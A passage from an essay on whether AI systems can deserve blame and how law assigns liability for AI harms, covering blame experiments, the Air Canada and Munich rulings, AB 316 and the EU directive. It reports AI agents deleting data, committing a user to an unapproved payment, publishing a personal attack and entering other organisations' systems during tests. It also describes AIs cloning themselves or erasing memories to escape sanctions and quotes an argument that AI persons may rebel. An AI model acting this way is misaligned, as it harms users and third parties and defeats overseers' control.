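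Steve Petersen has defended the contented AI servant as a harmless alternative, comparing it to a person who happily washes dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the example of Robo-Jeeves, a butler who shares all its owner's opinions and would gladly die to spare him a one per cent risk of death. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) adds that a human dishwasher takes the job to serve his own interests, whereas a servile AI gives its own interests less weight than its owner's. He concludes that an AI person must be able to reject human values, and even to rebel if people oppress it badly enough.

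The freedom that would make the AI bookkeeper responsible for its thefts would also make it more likely to surprise people, a risk its clients never agreed to. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that it might be wise never to create AI that deserves such freedom. If makers cannot give an AI the freedom it would deserve without endangering others, they should not create it. But if they created it anyway, their wrong would not excuse the AI's own wrongs, just as a man's burglary is not excused because his parents should never have had him.

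### Copies and altered memories

To blame an AI bookkeeper for a theft last year, we need to know which AI did it. John Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning one we use to hold people to account. Following Locke, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that both blame for past acts and promises about future ones depend on a self that lasts. Present chatbots lack such a self. A persona may behave similarly in many conversations, but similar behavior doesn't show that a single self is present in all of them, just as two equally polite waiters are two different people. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a system like ChatGPT is an abstract model that may run on a different server each time, which makes it hard to say what a court would be punishing.

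The bookkeeper has a continuing memory, but it might also be able to copy itself. Suppose it makes a copy on Monday, steals on Tuesday and makes another copy on Wednesday. Monday's copy is innocent, like a thief's identical twin, even if it would have stolen the money too. Wednesday's copy remembers planning the theft and has the values that led to it. If memory and character make someone the same person over time, that copy is as guilty as the original, and neither is less guilty because there are two of them. The client should still get the £40,000 back only once.

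Someone could also alter the AI's memory. Locke held that people are accountable only for what they can be conscious of having done. He accepted that courts punish a drunk man for acts he can't remember, because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence. With an AI, an examiner might be able to tell the difference. But if forgetting were an excuse, a dishonest AI could erase its memory of each theft. It should not be excused, because it knew what it had done when it erased the memory. A hacker could also give an honest AI a vivid false memory of stealing, which would make it feel guilty. Reliable records of the AI's actions would be better evidence than its memories.

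A merger is a harder case. If the thief combined with an honest AI, the resulting AI would remember both lives. When two companies merge, the new one usually takes on their debts, and the combined AI could repay the client on the same basis. Whether the client could fairly resent the combined AI depends on how much of the thief remains in it, and that question may have no exact answer.

Retraining raises a similar question about whether a system is still the same one. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) says a major update may create a different subject, whose moral status needs a new assessment. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) ties a system's identity to its function and to the norms of the people who design and use it. That account could help a hospital decide whether the system it is using on a patient is the same one it used a month ago.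 It works less well for blame, because a burglar who can no longer pick locks is still the person who committed the burglaries.

### What could count as a sanction

In the newsletter case, switching the software off and returning the money would be enough. The bookkeeper might also deserve a sanction, and some familiar sanctions would work on it. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AIs with property can be deterred because they have something to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a model in which agents put up cryptocurrency as collateral for any damage they cause. Losing that collateral would matter to the bookkeeper because it wants money for its history of the town. Taking collateral from a system that cares about nothing would compensate the victim but wouldn't punish anyone.

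Prison would be harder to replicate for an AI. If a court paused the AI bookkeeper for five years, it might not notice the time passing, though it would have lost its clients and its friends would be older. Keeping it awake on an isolated server for five years could be much worse than a human prison sentence, especially if it thought faster than we do. Shutting it down permanently might amount to execution, or it might matter very little if a copy kept running elsewhere.

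Retraining a present model is a repair. But if a court had the bookkeeper retrained until it no longer wanted to steal, this would resemble what the dean did to Beth. It would also deny the AI the freedom to work out its own values, which Schwitzgebel and Garza think it deserves. Retraining could therefore be one of the harshest punishments for an AI with a will, unless the AI requested it.

The bookkeeper could also try to escape punishment. Leibo and colleagues note that people find it hard to evade sanctions because they can't easily change their bodies or relationships, whereas an AI might clone itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to "phoenix companies", whose owners abandon one company's debts and carry on the business through another. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* suggests that identity would be easier to certify for some robots, such as one that keeps its only memory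 and does all its thinking in its own hardware, with no way to make a backup. Such a robot could not avoid its sentence by leaving a copy to serve it. But its makers would have to build it that way, and an AI that was free to change itself might find a way to make a backup.

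## Whether holding AI responsible lets people off

If a court could punish the AI bookkeeper for its theft, the firm that made it might be relieved, because its clients could be angry with the AI instead. Many people object to blaming any AI because they fear that the more we blame it, the less we will blame the people behind it. This objection assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide among them.

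### Blame and compensation

Suppose an officer orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the soldier does it willingly. Both know that this is murder. The officer is fully to blame because he freely gave the order, and the soldier is fully to blame because she could have refused. Neither one's guilt reduces the other's. If a second officer had also signed the order, the first would be no less guilty.

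The blame a person deserves depends on their own control, knowledge and reasons. If the officer had held a gun to the soldier's head, she would deserve less blame because of the threat, not because the officer was guilty. The same is true when one of the parties is an AI. Even if the PocketOS agent deserved blame for deleting the data, Railway and PocketOS would be no less at fault for the precautions they neglected. An AI's good record can count in its makers' favour, as the bookkeeper's ten honest years did, but only because it shows that the makers had no warning.

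Compensation for a loss is a fixed sum, so if one defendant pays less, another has to pay more or the victim goes without. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the American rules with an injury that costs the victim $100,000. If a jury finds the victim 1 per cent at fault, a wealthy defendant 1 per cent and a poorer one 98 per cent, then under one rule her compensation is reduced only by her own share, and she can recover at most $99,000. Some rules make each defendant pay only its own share, while others let her collect the full $99,000 from the wealthy one.

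An AI with no money could therefore leave the victim without full compensation. If damages were $100,000, the jury assigned 40 per cent of the fault to the AI, and everyone else paid only their own share, nobody would pay the remaining $40,000.

Blame and compensation are easy to confuse because "responsible" can mean either "to blame" or "obliged to pay", and because juries often express fault in percentages that add up to 100. Percentages are a sensible way to divide compensation, but they can't show how much blame there is in total. A jury dividing 100 points might give the officer and the soldier 50 each, and do the same for two cyclists who carelessly knocked over a pedestrian. Psychologists often measure blame this way too, which limits what their experiments can show.

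### Whether people blame AI

Discussions of these experiments often merge three claims: that people blame AI, that they blame humans less when AI is involved, and that they behave worse when they can delegate to AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could blame an AI without blaming any human less, or use an AI to cheat without blaming it.

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado told 50 people about an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. Participants rated the AI's blame and the user's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they gave the user an average of 87 and the AI 47. Both pairs add up to well over 100, so the participants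 as a group were not dividing a fixed amount of blame.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, after teaching them what counts as fault in law. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case, most often when an AI had leaked a manuscript or deleted a company's data. Critics of blaming AI fear reactions like that of one juror, who gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for a deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately.

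Older experiments found much the same. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 people judge an agent that knowingly risked serious harm. Participants blamed a robot about as much as a human or a company, and thought it was similarly aware of the risk. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used a story about an AI system and a risky fertiliser, and found that people blamed the system more if they thought it knew of the danger. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people. Participants blamed designers and users more when the outcome seemed unfair or harmful, but this hardly affected how much they blamed the AI, which depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

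The first claim therefore has good support, although most of the evidence comes from people reading short stories about harm to strangers.

### Whether people blame humans less

The evidence for the second claim conflicts. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating evidence. Participants held the human reviewer less responsible when the AI had done more of the work. On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's average responsibility score fell from 5.6 to 3.9, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But in the version where the AI did the most, the reviewer did little more than look for procedural errors. That reviewer had less control, so participants may have been right to assign them less responsibility.

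Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite in four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. In one version, they rated an employee's responsibility at about 65 out of 100 when the other member was an AI, compared with 51 when it was a human. People who imagined being on the team also accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI. This was partly because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

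However, participants answered on a slider that divided responsibility between the two partners. Someone who thinks an AI cannot be responsible has to move the slider towards the human, even if they blame that human no more than usual.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) shows that the result can depend on whether people divide a fixed total of responsibility or rate each party separately. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among an AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. In the second, 163 people rated each party separately. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film made them blame it more, but they did not blame anyone else significantly less. In the third, 101 people again divided 100 per cent. The company's share fell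 when the AI seemed more human, but the drop was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

Forced division can't explain everything, though. In the third study of *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether it was a human or a machine. Carro and Lagnado found something similar with separate scales. When they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user who had only asked for money averaged 28 for blame instead of 50. The two groups of participants came from different recruitment rounds, so they may have differed in other ways. Adding another human to the story, a careless developer, also reduced blame for the user, while blame for the AI hardly changed.

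People may also be harder on others than on themselves. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. Prompting them to reflect on their own part reduced this tendency. Unlike the participants in the lending studies, who only imagined making mistakes, these students had real mistakes to explain.

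In other situations, an AI's involvement exposes a person to more blame. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blamed a human more if the human could in theory have taken control, even if there was no time to do so. This could help explain how an operator ends up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Nguyen and colleagues tried removing the AI. After their jurors had divided the fault, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide it again without the AI. Three jurors had first given identical answers about the leaked manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

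| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company, and the second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted only her own share, she could recover $90,000 under the first juror's division and $75,000 under the third's.

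Telling jurors that they couldn't blame the AI did not reliably make them blame the company. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead. This is partly because the remaining shares have to grow when one party is removed. But in 26 of the 95 judgements that allowed the comparison, the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

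An AI's involvement seems to reduce the blame placed on people in some situations and increase it in others. A clearer test would describe the same human mistake with and without an AI, keep the person's powers the same, and let participants rate each party separately.

### Whether people behave worse when they delegate

The third claim has stronger support. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments. In one, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn the most by always reporting a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed the program in one of three ways:

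| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of honest or dishonest reports | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

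A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. But the 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone who left the dial near the middle counted as a partial cheat but may not have thought of it as cheating.

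Vague instructions may matter more than the use of a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85 per cent. These results don't show that people cheated because they could blame the machine afterwards.

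Human and machine agents differed more in how they followed instructions than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 per cent of them in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the dice experiment. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a dishonest manager who replaces a human assistant with a compliant machine loses someone who might have refused. This makes the manager's own honesty more important and does not excuse the manager.

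Another experiment, on carelessness, asked people in finance and human resources to find errors in documents from an assistant, which the researchers presented as an AI tool, a human employee or an AI employee (AEA RCT Registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*). *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was presented as an "employee". Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the AI's rose by 8.

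The effect was not general, however. Success magazine reports that 813 responses counted as reliable and that the differences across the full sample were small. Managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored work 16 per cent less when it came from an AI teammate called Alex-3 than when it came from an unnamed tool. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, the same group shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. In one manager's organisation, people would respond to an error by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake.

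These managers checked less and held the AI more accountable, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. They may have trusted the AI more because their companies did. Thinking of the AI as a colleague also can't explain why they checked less, since managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work.

### Blame laundering and shared responsibility

The September 2026 panel of MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group warned of "blame laundering", in which an organisation passes off its own failures as the AI's. About 21 of the 29 panellists (72 per cent) agreed that treating AI agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, but their agreement doesn't show how often organisations launder blame. The example of Kevin suggests that it could happen without any plan to deceive, because everyone may ask why Kevin sent the wrong invoices and overlook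 who let Kevin send invoices unchecked.

Hyungrae Noh of Pusan National University defends a different approach, in which people and AI systems share responsibility. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, the proposal responds to the responsibility gap. It would extend responsibility to harms that nobody intended or foresaw, and divide the resulting duties between people and AI.

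Sharing duties with an AI need not excuse anyone. Suppose a school's AI agent emails one pupil's report to another family. The agent's duty might be to notice the error and recall the message, while the staff would have to tell both families and correct the address list. This could fix the error faster than leaving everything to the staff. But if the agent never notices, the school can't satisfy the parents by saying that noticing was the agent's job. Someone at the school still has to check that the agent can do its part.

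The warning about blame laundering is a good reason to keep asking what people did, but it doesn't show that an AI could never deserve blame. A company might use an AI's guilt as a bad excuse for its own conduct, just as an officer might point to the guilt of his soldiers, but the AI would still be guilty.

Some laws effectively forbid juries to blame the AI, but victims may still end up bearing part of the AI's share of the loss, so the rules also have to settle who covers that share. The obvious candidate is the company that deployed the AI, for much the same reason that a delivery company pays when its driver dents a parked car.

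## How the law assigns liability for present AI systems

A delivery company has to pay for a car its driver dents if the driver broke a legal duty. Present AI systems are not legal persons, so they have no legal duties to break. Anyone harmed by one has to claim against a person or company under a legal rule that makes that defendant liable.

### Four ways to claim

Suppose a landscaping firm asks its AI agent to order weedkiller. The usual product is out of stock, so the agent orders one five times as strong. The crew sprays it as usual and kills a neighbour's apple trees. The neighbour could try four kinds of claim, though the details vary between countries.

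She could sue the firm for negligence. She would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. A defendant can be liable for negligence without deserving blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. England's Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, although one of the judges, Lord Denning, accepted that she was not morally at fault.

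AI agents make foreseeability harder to prove. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer can't predict which error a model will make and a user can't predict which steps an agent will choose. The legal scholar Anat Lior suggests asking only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, much as a driver with epilepsy can foresee a seizure but not its timing. Yao thinks this can establish that someone owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault between the firm and the agent's developer. It is also unclear how much care is reasonable. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that care that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards settle.

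The neighbour could instead bring a product liability claim against the developer. She would have to prove that a defect in the agent killed her trees, but in principle not that anyone was careless. A kettle that gives people electric shocks is defective however carefully the factory made it. Defects are harder to identify in an agent, because every agent makes some mistakes and one wrong order proves little. The claim becomes closer to negligence in many American states, where she would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as one that requires approval before the agent substitutes a chemical.

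American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

If an employee had carelessly ordered the wrong weedkiller, the neighbour could sue the firm as the employer. She would have to prove that the employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job, but not that the firm itself was at fault. When an AI agent places the order, there is no employee or other person whose legal wrong the firm could be liable for.

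In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says he thinks the law should treat an AI agent as if it were an agent in the legal sense. He argues that a company would have to answer for mistakes in summaries written by people, and that excusing it when AI writes them would reward it for replacing people. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) oppose applying the law of agency directly, because it concerns a relationship to which two people consent and controls human agents through incentives and penalties. They would instead use it as a list of harms to prevent, partly through the interfaces that connect AI agents to other systems. For example, a supplier's ordering system could reject an AI agent's order for any chemical that the firm using the agent had not approved in advance.

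These proposals are compatible, because a firm can build better barriers and still pay when they fail. PYMNTS reports that a US court has already used agency law in a case about AI, letting discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The theory works better there than it would for the weedkiller, because it could make a company liable that is able to pay.

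Finally, the neighbour could look for a rule of strict liability, under which she would have to prove only that a certain kind of activity caused her loss. Courts and legislatures mostly reserve such rules for unusual dangers, such as explosives or an escaped tiger. The same AI agent may arrange meetings and order chemicals, so it is hard to call its use dangerous in general. Yao reports that the legal scholar David Vladeck nevertheless thinks strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI. The neighbour would not have to argue about what the firm could have foreseen, but she would still have to prove causation, which could be difficult if the firm's agent had relied on advice from the supplier's agent.

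### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

Some legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. An American politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A chatbot that invents a bribery scandal about the politician may have no state of mind that a court would recognise, and the company that runs it may not know that the statement exists.

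In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that rules of this kind could make the use of AI immune from liability. They propose to treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and to hold the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards. A court could presume that these people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not owe others less care because they use an AI in place of a human agent.

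They compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product. Judges made it hard for politicians to sue for defamation so that people would not be afraid to discuss public affairs, but that reason doesn't apply to a program, which can't be afraid. For copyright, they suggest shielding AI companies from liability if they take a series of reasonable steps to prevent infringement, even if some infringing output still gets through.

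Their proposal lets a court decide a claim without settling whether an AI has beliefs or feelings. But a developer that feared a lawsuit over every false sentence might stop its chatbot from answering questions about politicians, and voters would lose the accurate answers too. This danger is smaller under a standard of reasonable care than under strict liability, though courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable.

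### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI summaries

Two decisions show how courts and tribunals deal with false statements by AI. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought two flights, and the airline then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page explaining this policy.

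Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of these. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

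Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case is famous for that suggestion, but the wording is his, not Air Canada's. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Air Canada said it would comply with the decision. This tribunal's small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how judges are likely to react to this defence than of what the law requires elsewhere.

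Google lost a similar argument in a German judgment of 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary called the shop a scam, accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and linked them to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

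A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held that Google's AI summaries were Google's own statements, because they used new words, followed their own structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever makes it, and added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

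The court also noticed something like a responsibility gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it does for ordinary search results, then perhaps nobody would have to correct a false summary that took some research to disprove. The court thought it might be reasonable to require checks only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources.

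The ruling was an interim order requiring Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law allows such an order without any fault by the defendant, but damages for the same wrong normally require intention or negligence. The ruling therefore doesn't show that Google would have to compensate everyone its summaries describe incorrectly.

The Munich ruling may not last. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on the Munich view and lists similar rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question. But *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) reports that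 on 1 June a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because it thought users understood them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so both rulings could stand, but the two courts disagree about how readers understand AI summaries.

### California's AB 316 and the Federal Trade Commission

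Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not have been liable before. A Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025) quotes the state's long-standing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and the neighbour would still have to prove such a lack of care. The landscaping firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the weedkiller on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. These defences are very similar,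 so the value of AB 316 to victims will depend on how strictly judges separate them. If judges accept Lior's general test of foreseeability, the second defence will rarely succeed for kinds of failure that developers have already reported.

Federal regulators have taken a similar position. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies about "rogue" AI. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he placed accountability on the human operators rather than their tools. His warning indicates whom the agency may pursue, but it is not a rule and does not bind courts hearing private claims.

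Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that two years before, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. That objection is consistent with his later position if the company running an agent is using it for its own business, because the agent's conduct is then part of the company's conduct. The two are harder to reconcile if the FTC pursues a developer for what a customer's agent did.

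### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union (EU) planned two new laws but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 to help victims bring claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

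The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in force. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. The new directive counts software as a product, which was in doubt before, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

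Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider that a product may keep learning after it is sold, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias's conclusion about the robot dog therefore does not hold for compensation. The injured child's parents would not have to show that Sony could have predicted the gallop, only that a toy that injures children by galloping indoors is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

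Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers keep some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it.

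Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Tom, whose care robot pulled him too hard, could claim if the robot was defective, even though on Porter's account nobody may be to blame. The directive would not have covered PocketOS's database, Moffatt's fare or the German publishers' reputation, so they would all have needed to claim under some other law.

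### Yao's three types of interaction

These laws do not specify how to divide a loss between an AI agent's user and its developer. Yao would divide it according to how the person and the AI were working together when the harm occurred.

In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator or a text editor. In collaborative planning, the person and the AI each supply part of a plan. Usually the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, but these roles can be reversed, as when a lawyer follows an AI's research. In autonomous drift, the AI no longer follows any plan the person could be said to have endorsed.

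To classify a harmful step, a court would read the log of the interaction and ask four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, for example one that is irreversible or affects third parties, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

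The answer to the second question usually determines the type. A step that serves the person's goal is still collaborative planning even if it was unauthorised, while a step that serves a new goal is drift. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but not the type.

In one hypothetical case, a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds into a converter, gets the wrong number of kilograms and gives too much medicine. The nurse is using the converter purely as a tool, so the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.

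In the second case, which is real, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He couldn't pay that, but he paid nearly €4,000 to attend after the organisers threatened to bar him. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to an end Heyneman had chosen. The closest human comparison is an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal but doesn't control the methods and usually isn't liable for them. Yao would therefore look first to whoever built or supplied an agent that could commit a user to such a sum without a spending cap or a request for approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts.

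The third is drift. Drawing on lawsuits against Character.AI, Yao imagines a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm himself, although nothing he asked for led there. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons a delivery round to run a personal errand. The employer is not liable for what the employee does on the errand. Likewise, the user would not be liable for the chatbot's drift, and the developer would be strictly liable for a product that could drift so far without checking what the user wanted.

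One incident can involve more than one type. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. The agent's operator had told it to fix bugs and blog about them, which was collaborative planning. In Yao's analysis, the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack.

Yao's questions are practical because a court can answer them from records, without looking for an intention inside the model. The comparisons with human workers are weaker than they first appear. When a contractor or an employee who strays from the job causes harm, the victim can sue that person. The victim can't sue an AI, so Yao holds the developer liable instead, which the older rules do not require. Treating the user like a contractor's client could also reduce liability for vague instructions, since someone who says only "get me into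 Davos" controls less of the method than someone who gives careful instructions. Yao's exception for users who knowingly grant unlimited authority is therefore important, given what Köbis and colleagues found about vague instructions and cheating.

### What the 2026 test incidents leave unsettled

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. A developer that trains a model, sets its task and runs the test is the obvious defendant, so Yao's problem of dividing the loss between user and developer hardly arises. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was liable, which is too pessimistic about compensation. It is still uncertain whether a claim against the developer would succeed.

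An organisation that sued for negligence would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers on the internet and that its barriers fell below a reasonable standard. Inadequate barriers become easier to prove with each incident that developers disclose, because later developers can't say they had no warning. Proving a loss may be harder. If a model only viewed the organisation's systems without causing damage, the only loss may be the cost of the investigation, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. The developer might also argue that the organisation's own poor security contributed, and AB 316 would not prevent that argument.

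Criminal law is a worse fit. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only to someone who accesses a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Staff who believed that the target was a simulation did not intend to enter anyone's real system, and prosecutors can't charge the model. Zweifel-Keegan notes that hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could still make someone liable for compensation, but using those standards to convict people of serious crimes would mean punishing them for something they neither intended nor knew about.

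A pending case about the same statute may settle whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission but Amazon had not, and the court held that the customers' permission was not enough. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon, so the case does not address a developer that never meant its model to leave the test.

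The outcome would also depend heavily on evidence that the developer controls. The organisation may not know that an AI was responsible until the developer says so, and the developer holds the logs of what the model did and what the staff told it. Yao suggests that courts should hold missing or incomplete logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. If an outside contractor helped to set up the test, its contract with the developer may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away the organisation's right to sue either of them.

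## Whether independent AI needs separate rules

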